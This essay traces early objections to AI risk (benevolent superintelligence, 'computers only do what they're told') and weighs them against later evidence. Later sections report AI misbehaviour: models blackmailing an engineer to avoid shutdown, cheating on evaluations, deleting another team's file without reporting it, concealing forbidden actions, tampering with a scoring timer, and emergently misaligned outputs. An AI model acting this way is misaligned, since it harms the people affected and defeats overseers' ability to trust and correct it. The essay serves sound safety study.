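# Early objections to AI risk and how they have aged

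## What were the early skeptics objecting to?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, by acting in ways its makers did not intend. The worry dates back to at least 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler wrote that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing said that people should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Between roughly 2000 and 2015, a small number of philosophers and computer scientists developed the worry into a detailed argument, but it did not persuade most AI experts.

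The skeptics held, for many reasons, that the risk did not deserve concern or did not deserve work yet. Some expected a very intelligent machine to be kind. Others thought that people could unplug it, that it would stay a tool, or that it was centuries away. These objections address different parts of the argument, and a person can accept one while rejecting the rest.

### The argument as it stood in 2014

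The case for concern had five steps:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that performs at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, including new ones, is possible and might arrive within decades.
2. It may become powerful quickly, and may go on to superintelligence, which is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.
3. Its goals need not match human goals.
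4. Most goals give a capable system reasons to keep itself running and to gain resources and power.
5. So a powerful AI could cause a catastrophe without any hostility. Indifference is enough, because people depend on resources that the AI could put to other uses.

The idea behind step 2 comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at all intellectual work could design an even better machine, and so on in an "intelligence explosion". He thought that human survival depended on building such a machine early.

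The main source for step 4 is *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The reasoning comes from economics, and Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) summarizes it. Suppose a system prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will travel in circles and use up its resources for nothing. A system that can rewrite itself has reason to remove flaws like this one, and by a theorem in economics, an agent without them behaves as if it were maximizing the expected value of some score. Staying switched on usually raises the expected score, and so does having more matter and energy, so the agent tends to seek both. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" and claimed only that they would appear unless designers deliberately counteracted them.

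Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute (renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013), did much to connect the steps to human extinction. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and based its case on step 5. It said that because nobody knew how to build human-level AI, nobody could be confident about whether it would arrive in the next few decades.

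The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom gave steps 3 and 4 the names still used today in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He called step 3 the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He called step 4 the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because these are useful for a wide range of final goals. He listed five such aims: preserving oneself, keeping one's present goals, becoming smarter, improving technology, and acquiring resources. Even a small goal can generate these aims. An agent that has to make 32 paperclips can make them and then keep checking the count. Each check adds a little certainty, so the agent has a reason to go on acquiring resources if it gives up nothing to get them and has no better use for them.

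Bostrom attached qualifications that critics often missed. The orthogonality thesis concerns which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build, and he allowed that people might manage to build a superintelligence that values human welfare. An agent surrounded by equally strong rivals also might not benefit from grabbing resources. By themselves, the theses therefore support a fairly cautious conclusion. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) set out the argument of Bostrom's book premise by premise, ending with the claim that the first superintelligence *could* have the power and the reason to do things that lead to extinction. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed the book's central thesis as the stronger claim that catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of an intelligence explosion. The stronger claim needs further premises about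 how hard it is to give a machine the right goals and whether people would notice in time that they had failed.

An obvious objection is that engineers could test an AI in a closed environment and release it only if it behaved well. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) answered with the "treacherous turn," the idea that a system with bad goals and enough foresight would behave well during the tests in order to be released. The argument is coherent, but as Philosophical Disquisitions pointed out at the time, it implies that no amount of good behavior can rule out danger, since safe and dangerous systems would both behave well. Bostrom did not say how far a long record of harmless conduct should lower the estimated risk.

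### The replies in circulation

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a survey that first appeared in December 2014, collected the answers people were giving to this argument. The survey is not neutral, since Kaj Sotala worked at MIRI and both authors took the risk seriously, but it names the skeptics and reports their reasons. It also includes a slower variant of step 2, which would still be possible even if a sudden takeover were ruled out. In this variant, society might hand over one decision after another to AGIs because they are cheaper and better at the work, until replacing them is no longer practical.

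They concluded that anyone who wants to ignore AGI risk completely has to believe at least one of four propositions, and believe it confidently:

- AGI is very remote.
- There is no major risk from AGI even if someone creates it.
- Researchers can do very little effective work at this stage.
- It would not matter if AGIs destroyed humanity.

Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, and the cognitive scientists Douglas Hofstadter and Steven Pinker thought AGI was a long way off, and Selmer Bringsjord called belief in AGI this century a matter of faith. Joanna Bryson argued that its dangers would be no worse than those of other technologies. Blay Whitby observed that the most intelligent people have not historically ended up with the most authority. The physicist David Deutsch denied that superintelligence was possible, arguing that human minds can already reason about anything and that a computer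 could at best do it faster. Other writers argued that AGI would take a long time to develop and that safety work would fit the real systems better if it came later. Eric Dietrich and Hugo de Garis argued that human extinction would not matter.

Sotala and Yampolskiy answered the first proposition by arguing that experts disagreed too widely for anyone to be sure whether AGI was near or far. They also compared AGI with asteroid impacts, which have about a 0.1% chance of threatening civilization in a given century, even on a pessimistic estimate of one such impact per hundred thousand years. People generally regard asteroid defense as worth studying, and Sotala and Yampolskiy thought AGI within a century was considerably more likely than such an impact.

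The list of four omits a reason that the survey accepts earlier, which is that doing nothing could also be reasonable if the available measures required too many resources. Two philosophers cited in the survey made a similar point. Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is a scarce resource that should not be spent on unlikely futures, and Daniel Dennett called the subject an "imprudent pastime" that distracts from nearer threats. Someone can hold that view without being confident of any of the four propositions.

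The main objections line up with the argument as follows.

| Objection | Step it attacks | Proposition it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Greater intelligence brings moral goodness | 3 (goals need not match) | No major risk |
| Computers do only what people program them to do | 3 (goals need not match) | No major risk |
| People could switch a dangerous machine off | The move from 4 (reasons to keep power) to 5 (catastrophe) | No major risk |
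| AI would remain a tool | 4 (reasons to keep power) | No major risk |
| Only a conscious machine could be dangerous | 3 and 4 (a machine without a mind has no goals) | No major risk |
| Human-level AI is centuries away | 1 (the timing, not the possibility) | AGI is very remote |
| No single AI would suddenly outgrow the world | 2 (power may come quickly) | No major risk |
| The worry is a gamble on tiny probabilities | None; it attacks the case for acting on the argument | None of the four |
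| It is too early for safety research | None; it attacks the case for acting now | Little effective work possible |
| People would merge with AI | 5 (people would gain the same powers) | No major risk |

Timing was the most common objection in at least one collection. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015) lists answers to individual critics and tags each by the kind of objection. Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed MIRI, wrote nine of the answers. Six of the nine deal with timelines, and three deal with what he called "malevolence confusion", the assumption that the worry is about machines turning hostile. Muehlhauser disagreed with these critics, and he chose both which ones to include and how to tag their objections. Even so, an objection to hostile machines misses the argument as originally stated, because step 5 doesn't require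 hostility.

### What most AI researchers thought

The closest thing to an official view came from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. In 2008 its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, convened a panel on the long-term future of AI. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the panel's three teams, which covered near-term questions, speculative long-term outcomes, and law and ethics. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became well known as skeptics.

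An AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI met in California in February 2009. That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*. The group suggested explaining to the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were and focusing on shorter-term problems. It also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that people could study how likely one was.

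This was an interim summary by the two chairs, with no vote and no probabilities, so we don't know how much dissent the word "overall" covers. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* cites one dissenter on the panel, David McAllester, who thought machines might outthink people within a couple of decades and called self-improving machines an "incredibly dangerous scenario".

Bart Selman, the panel's other chair, recalled in the later slides *Intelligence Explosion* a general feeling in 2009 that the field needed careful study but no urgent action, and that warnings from outsiders were alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently. The main reason Selman gave was that machines had finally begun to see and hear.

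The skeptics and the advocates of AI safety work disagreed less than the headlines suggested. Slate Star Codex pointed out that skeptics in the press kept making the same two points, that nobody was anywhere near human-level AI and that banning AI research would be foolish. The leading advocates of safety work agreed with both. The two sides disagreed about whether that work should start anyway.

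### How today's systems are made

Much of the early debate pictured an AI as a program whose developers write its goals into the code. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for guarantees about the motives of an AI that rewrites itself, and used the chess computer Deep Blue to show what kind they meant. Nobody could prove in advance that Deep Blue would beat Garry Kasparov, but an engineer who inspected it might see that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones.

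Companies build today's leading systems differently. Engineers write the code for a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and for a training procedure that adjusts them. At each point in an enormous body of text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The procedure then shifts the numbers slightly so that the piece that actually came next would have scored higher. Repeating this a vast number of times produces a language model. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, on ratings of its answers by people or other models, and on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. No one writes the final numbers by hand, and no one can find a goal by inspecting them, as an engineer might with Deep Blue. The developer then runs the model as a chatbot, which answers messages,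 or as an agent, in which a surrounding program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task is done.

A few early writers allowed for AI built from neural networks. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and Omohundro said his argument applied whether a system consisted of neural nets or theorem provers. Most of the field did not expect the shift to neural networks, and Selman remarked that many researchers had moved away from them before they began to succeed. Because of this shift, skeptics can no longer assume that programmers choose an AI's goals line by line, nor can those who warn of AI risk assume that the system has a single well-defined score to maximize.

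### Three questions for each objection

Each old objection raises three separate questions: whether its factual premise held, whether its conclusion followed from that premise, and whether the advice based on it was good. The answers can differ, as they do for the 2009 panel. The chairs wrote that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing, which was a fair description of the field that year. Their report gave no argument, from that premise or any other, for its conclusion that loss of control was unlikely. Yet the research it recommended on verifying how complex systems behave was worth doing whether or not the skeptics were right.

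## Does greater intelligence bring moral goodness?

A common reply to the argument is that any machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be wise enough to leave it alone. The reply denies step 3, that an AI's goals need not match human goals. People have defended it in three ways:

- Reason can discover moral truths, and a mind that discovers them will act on them.
- Cooperation pays, so any clever agent will treat others well for its own sake.
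- Smarter people and better-educated societies have tended to be kinder, so a machine smarter than any human should be kinder still.

In the late 1990s, Yudkowsky expected that a superintelligence would work out what was right and do it, so he saw no need to plan its values. He later became a leading opponent of this view, and he recounts it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), an essay on his early mistakes.

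### Kant, Hume and the orthogonality thesis

The idea that reason leads to goodness comes mainly from the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that morality is a requirement of reason, so acting wrongly is irrational. David Hume had argued that reason works out how to get what a person wants but cannot make them want it. The philosopher David Chalmers applied this dispute to AI in 2010. According to a summary of his paper *The Singularity*, most proposals for giving a machine good values assume that Hume was right and that values are independent of intelligence. If Kant was right, people will have less control over a superintelligent machine's values, but a more rational machine will have better ones.

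Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view most naturally, but his argument for it could hold even if Kant was right. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is equally useful whatever the ends are. Even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational being, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp those facts or respond to them.

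Bostrom also warned against judging possible minds by human ones. The political philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem about as different as two people can be, yet their brains had nearly the same structure. Any link between intelligence and kindness in humans is therefore drawn from a very small part of the range of possible minds.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was uneasy about separating goals from intelligence so sharply, although he did so in his own work. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), he called reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse a stupid goal, "out of harmony with the Cosmos", and wanted a definition of intelligence that would reflect this. Muehlhauser replied that the goal was stupid only by the standards of Goertzel's own goals. Defining intelligence to include good judgment about goals would not answer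 the argument for concern, which requires only that a machine could outplan everyone, whether or not it met that definition.

In a more recent paper, *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung defends the thesis against the Kantian position. That position combines moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, with internalism, the view that judging something to be right necessarily motivates a person to do it. Dung predicts that a superintelligence with harmful final goals would usually keep them, however good its moral judgment. He also argues, more tentatively, that the thesis would hold for a superintelligence made with something like today's methods, especially reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system so that it earns a higher score, and a developer can award that score for almost anything.

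### Would kindness pay?

Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways greater intelligence might lead an AI to treat people well. The AI might get something in return, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or value human welfare for its own sake. They concluded that each was either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless people deliberately designed for it.

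*Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010) reports from a talk by Fox that kindness done in expectation of a return results from other people's capacity to monitor, punish and reward, and that people may be unable to do any of these to a superintelligence. This is a serious problem for the claim that cooperation is in an agent's own interest. Humans cooperate partly because no one is stronger than everyone else put together. As a machine becomes more capable than the people around it, it needs them less and they can do less to stop it, so greater intelligence would weaken this motive to cooperate.

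A lasting disposition to be honest can help an agent where case-by-case calculation fails, because people prefer partners who will stay honest even when they could gain by cheating. But this advantage comes from being trusted, so a capable enough system could get it by imitating a kind character for as long as it needed partners. A system that could rewrite itself could also drop a real disposition once that disposition stopped being useful.

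An AI that valued human welfare for its own sake would not pose the problem, but intelligence alone doesn't give an AI that value. According to Cannon, Fox argued that neither simple nor complex goals necessarily lead to benevolence.

Some skeptics agreed that an AI would not automatically be nice but saw no cause for alarm. A 2016 post on the economics blog Econlib called this a "flimsy reason to worry", since no creature is automatically nice, humans included. But laws, reputations and rivals of similar strength restrain people. The post also rejected Yudkowsky's scenarios of an AI rapidly gaining overwhelming power. The comparison with people gives little comfort to anyone who doesn't reject those scenarios too.

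The psychologist Steven Pinker made the historical case for a link between intelligence and moral goodness in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which describes a long decline in violence and credits it partly to better abstract reasoning. Even if Pinker is right about the history, the people in it already cared about someone, so reasoning could persuade them that strangers were like their own families in the ways that mattered. A machine that began by caring about no one would have no such concern for reasoning to extend.

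Wider moral concern might not favor humans either. In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), the philosopher David Pearce imagines a superintelligence that could take up the perspective of every other being. He says it would not be especially friendly to humans, and that it is unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes" to survive in their present form. Someone who expects moral goodness to protect humanity therefore has to show that a good machine would want to keep humans around.

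### Petersen's case for an ethical superintelligence

A person can accept the orthogonality thesis and still expect any superintelligence that people actually build to be good. The philosopher Steve Petersen makes the best argument for this in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He argues, mostly from premises that Bostrom accepted, that an ethical superintelligence is more likely than Bostrom allowed.

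The argument begins with how hard it is to specify a goal. Even "maximize paperclips" leaves open whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometers long, clips so flimsy that they would snap on first use, or clips that exist only in a computer simulation. No programmer could settle every question like this in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal was.

Petersen argues that a machine could learn a final goal, despite a problem he calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine revises its goal because the goal falls short of some deeper standard, that standard was its real goal all along. If it revises the goal for no reason, it has not learned anything. Petersen answers that people often make a vague aim more exact by looking for the best fit among all their beliefs and desires. This standard of coherence has enough content to guide the search but is too formal to be a goal itself.

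Petersen then argues that coherence leads an agent to take other agents' goals into account:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its own future self. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense never cares about pain that lies on a future Tuesday, so she books surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anesthetic. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. She is at war with herself.
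2. Software can copy itself, merge with other software and rewrite itself. It therefore has no sharp line between its future self and a separate successor that carries on its goals.
3. The machine is itself a successor of the people who built it. In learning its own goal, it should consider what they wanted, which was paperclips that people could use.
4. The builders' goals have no sharp boundary with other people's goals. The machine ends up looking for the best fit among the goals of all creatures, and Petersen thinks that this plausibly is ethical reasoning.

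Petersen admits that his argument might not apply to a machine whose goal is simple enough to specify exactly, such as making as many paperclips as possible of one alloy, shape and size. He also points out that the argument depends on several claims that are each plausible but much less likely to all be true. Although his is the best case for the objection, he puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30% and agrees with Bostrom that the problem deserves serious attention.

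Petersen was right that machines would have to learn their goals, but assumed that they would have to do so by reasoning about them. Training can change how a language model behaves without giving the model any reason to change. Hume's dilemma doesn't arise for this process, so the search for coherence that was supposed to solve it is unnecessary.

The step from the machine's goals to its builders' goals is the weakest. Petersen concedes that coherence alone might not be enough, since a Caligula who wanted to maximize suffering could be coherent. The argument therefore depends on the machine adopting the purposes of those who came before it. In the comments under the Chalmers summary, one reader had similarly suggested that an AI told to value paperclips without limit might trace the instruction back to its maker's wish for profit, and from there to the wider aims of humanity. Another reader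 replied that an agent has no more reason to adopt what earlier agents cared about than what they hated.

That reply seems right. People know that natural selection shaped their desires in ways that led to reproduction, and many of them use contraception anyway. Knowing what its maker intended helps an agent that already wants to carry out those intentions. Petersen's argument therefore describes a good goal for developers to give a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine would arrive at that goal by itself.

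### What trained models know and what they do

If intelligence brought goodness, AI models should behave better as they become more capable, even when they aren't trained to. Researchers can now check whether this happens, as long as they separate a model's knowledge of right and wrong from its behavior.

Language models' moral knowledge has improved with their capability. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2021) tested language models on everyday moral judgments and found that larger models generally did better. Human writing is full of moral judgments, so a model that predicts the writing well has to predict the judgments too. Many early writers expected it to be much harder to give a machine this knowledge. Bostrom observed that programming languages have no built-in term for "happiness", and he thought it hopeless to code a complete description of human goals.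 He hoped that a machine could learn human values instead, but he regarded how to do this as an unsolved problem. Models have since learned a great deal about those values as a by-product of learning to predict text.

Good conduct does not follow automatically from this knowledge, as Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, a capable OpenAI model, and trained it further on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and receives code with an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight questions chosen for the main test, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some said that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice in reply to harmless requests. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had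 fixed in advance, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 6% of the time.

The control experiments help explain why. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user's request explained that it was for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the apparent intent behind the code, not just on its flaws. The model seems to have learned from human text what a malicious character is like, and a small amount of narrow training made it behave more like one, changing its conduct far more than its intelligence.

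Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on artificial documents about a "model spec", a developer's description of how a model should behave, before training them on examples of good behavior. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values, depending on which spec the earlier documents discussed. In these experiments, researchers changed a model's values while its intelligence stayed roughly the same, which is consistent with the orthogonality thesis.

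### Do more capable models cheat less?

Cheating on tasks is a useful test because models can often recognize it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to search transcripts of its cybersecurity tests for actions that broke the rules or went outside the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model analyzed sometimes attempted to cheat. In some cases a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then took it anyway. When researchers later asked models about their cheating, the models called it wrong less than half the time. AISI allows that some models may have misunderstood the rules, so part of the cheating may reflect poor judgment about what was allowed, but in other cases the model had the relevant knowledge and still cheated.

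In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks. Such cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to measure. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

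| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results fit the objection, but a new model usually comes with new safety training as well as new abilities, and either could explain the improvement. OpenAI's flagship, Astra, and its cheaper model, Sol, cheated at almost the same rate, which suggests that a developer's methods matter a good deal. Small gaps in the table mean little, since Faisal's confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to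 7.8%.

AISI directly tested whether more capable models attempt to cheat more or less often, and found no clear trend. It thinks that training techniques, including alignment training, substantially shape the behavior. The two organizations used different tasks, so their rates are not comparable. Neither set of results gives much reason to expect that capability alone will make models honest.

### How far does good training spread?

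Developers now put considerable effort into teaching models to behave well, which would be unnecessary if intelligence were enough to make them good. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes at length the character and values that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. According to the document, it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves.

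The harder problem is to make good conduct carry over to situations that the training did not cover. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Earlier research had tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and found that they sometimes behaved very badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a Claude model on similar dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results on separate audits. Training it to give people good advice about their own ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its misbehavior on the test to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced misbehavior by more than a factor of three, although this material had nothing to do with the test scenarios.

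These results partly support the old hope that moral understanding improves conduct. The researchers suspected that the advice training worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the correct answers. Such training can build on human moral concepts the model has already absorbed, an advantage few people in the early debate expected. But before this training, some models resorted to blackmail even though they had read many ethical arguments, and they needed the further training to act on what they knew.

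Anthropic's researchers disagree more about how long AI models will keep behaving well than about how well they behave today. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the company, judged most current language models "pretty well aligned". He said he would probably choose what the model Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection over what a typical human would want, though he thought it was close. He remained very worried about future models.

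Later evidence gives some support to that worry. In the December 2026 *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to the update, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The team has had to investigate unwanted behavior that includes cyberattacks on real people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. A superintelligence would face many situations unlike its training, so good behavior in familiar situations would be limited evidence of how it would act in new ones.

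## Do computers only do what they are programmed to do?

A skeptic who accepts that intelligence doesn't make a machine good can still deny that a machine could have bad goals of its own. On this view, a computer has only the purposes its programmers gave it, so a dangerous goal would have to come from a malicious or careless programmer. The objection is older than the electronic computer, and people still make it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of skeptics' arguments, lists the claim that drives toward self-preservation and control have to be "programmed in".

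### From Lovelace to Samuel

In 1843 the mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable calculating machine that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She wanted to dampen exaggerated hopes for the machine, not to calm fears about it. She also thought the engine could find an answer that nobody knew yet, as long as people knew the series of operations that would lead to it.

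Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the Turing test, replied that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency". He argued that people who deny this assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to study its answers and predict its answer to a new number.

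Turing also proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it partly by reward and punishment. A reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment would make it less likely to. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Turing thought it strange to say that such a machine could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

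By 1960, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, had written a checkers program that improved with practice. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication, warned about such programs in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that they could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play. He thought that machines could go beyond their designers' limitations and become dangerous by doing so, partly because they work so fast that people might not understand what a machine was doing until it had finished.

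The machines in Wiener's examples cause harm by pursuing the goals they were given, not by rebelling. A factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt because the plant makes far more bottles than it can sell. A military machine learns from war games whose rules for victory leave out something the country needs, and it wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener wrote that if people can't step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

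Samuel answered in *Science* that September that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that, apart from rare malfunctions, nothing came out of a machine that people had not put in. Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer had specified.

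Samuel held to this view. The abstract of Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and thought the computer had contributed a great deal to human progress. That was a fair verdict on the first twenty years. But Wiener had warned about machines that people could not correct in time, and Samuel himself said that computers had so far been used mainly to store and process information.

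### Two meanings of one sentence

"A computer does only what its programmers tell it to do" can mean that a computer carries out its instructions. Hardware faults aside, this is true of every program, including one that deletes the wrong files. With most software bugs, the computer followed its instructions exactly and the instructions were wrong. Knowing that a machine will execute its program is therefore no reason to expect a safe result.

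The sentence can also mean that a computer does what its programmers intended. That is false, though it would be reassuring if it were true, at least when the programmers meant well.

The objection is that all of a machine's behavior comes from its program, and people wrote the program, so the behavior must be what people chose. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people may not foresee what their instructions will lead to, as with Turing's number program, or may write down something different from what they want, as Wiener's factory owner did. Wiener noticed people making this mistake. They said that nothing could come out of a machine unless someone had put it in, and they often took this to mean that the machine must always remain under human control.

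Samuel conceded more than he seems to have realized when he allowed for "subsidiary intentions". A programmer may never have thought of an intention that follows from the program, and might be horrified by it. Omohundro's "drives" toward self-preservation and resources are subsidiary intentions in this sense, since an agent would have them because they serve whatever goal it already has. Someone can therefore accept Samuel's whole description of a machine and still accept step 4 of the argument for concern. Samuel's denial that a machine has a will doesn't answer the argument either, because it makes no difference to the owner of the bottle factory whether a machine can have a will, or whether it can understand anything, which the philosopher John Searle later denied.

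Even a machine that did exactly what people intended could be unsafe. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that a clearly expressed intention can still be irrational, misinformed or harmful.

### What engineers write when a machine learns

Training weakens even the true version of the claim. In an ordinary program, somebody wrote each rule that the computer follows. Samuel's checkers program was already different. Programs of this type rate a position on the board with a sum:

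value = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each *f* measures some feature of the position, such as how many more pieces one side has or how freely they can move. Each *w* is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, explains that the program started with features whose "correct signs and relative weights are unknown and unspecified". Samuel had not specified whether having more of a given feature was good or bad. The program worked that out from experience of play, using a method Samuel had written to let it find its own way of playing.

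With a modern neural network, nobody supplies even the list of features. Engineers choose the data, the learning procedure and the score, and the procedure searches for weights that earn a high score. Turing had described learning in much the same way, as a search for behavior "which will satisfy the teacher", and he expected that a very large number of solutions would do so. Some of the behaviors that earn a high score may be ones the engineers would reject if they saw them, but the procedure selects only for the score. When the finished model runs, the computer still follows instructions, but they tell it to do arithmetic with weights that no one chose.

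A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy earns some average score in training and has some true value, which is how well it does what the designers want. The designers hope that the score is "unhackable", meaning that switching from one policy to another never raises the score while lowering the true value. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, a 2022 paper, proves that if the machine may use any policy, including those that choose partly at random, the score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or if either the score or the true value is the same for every policy.

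Small changes in how often a machine takes each action produce small changes in both the score and the true value. Unless the two always rise and fall together, some change will raise the score and lower the true value. The theorem proves that such a change exists, but not that training will find it. An imperfect score can also be safe when a machine has only a limited set of policies to choose from. Still, the result shows why it isn't enough for a score to be roughly right.

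### The boat that didn't finish the race

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a well-known early case in which OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would reflect success in the race.

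The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the course, but it scored an average of 20% more than human players.

Suppose each target is worth 10 points, and a boat that completes the race hits 40 of them, for 400 points. Each circle in the lagoon hits three targets, for 30 points. If the boat can fit 16 circles into the same time, it scores 480 points, which is 20% more. Any person watching would prefer the boat that finished, but the learning procedure compares only the scores. It therefore makes circling more likely, with every instruction running as written.

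DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, used the same boat to explain how to give points for intermediate steps without changing which strategy is best. The points have to be "potential-based". In the simplest version, each position has a fixed value, and the agent receives the difference whenever it moves. Moving from a position worth 100 to one worth 130 earns 30 points, and going back loses 30, so a full circle earns nothing. The targets in the lagoon gave points again on every circuit, a fault that was easy to fix once somebody had noticed it.

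OpenAI also suggested more general remedies, including learning from human demonstrations and from human ratings of the agent's behavior. Both have since become standard. A language model first learns from human writing, and it usually understands what a person means by a request. Samuel was right that a machine is not a genie, at least in the sense that today's chatbots seldom interpret requests in a harmfully literal way. They cheat for a different reason, which is that their training rewards high scores.

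### Cheating in current models

METR, an organization that tests AI models, found reward hacking in 1–2% of task attempts by OpenAI's model o3 in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Reward Hacking*. The rate was 43 times higher when the model could see how the test calculated its score. In some cases, o3 tampered with the timer that measured its performance. No engineer wrote an instruction to do that, and a person who asks for a faster program wants the program itself to run faster.

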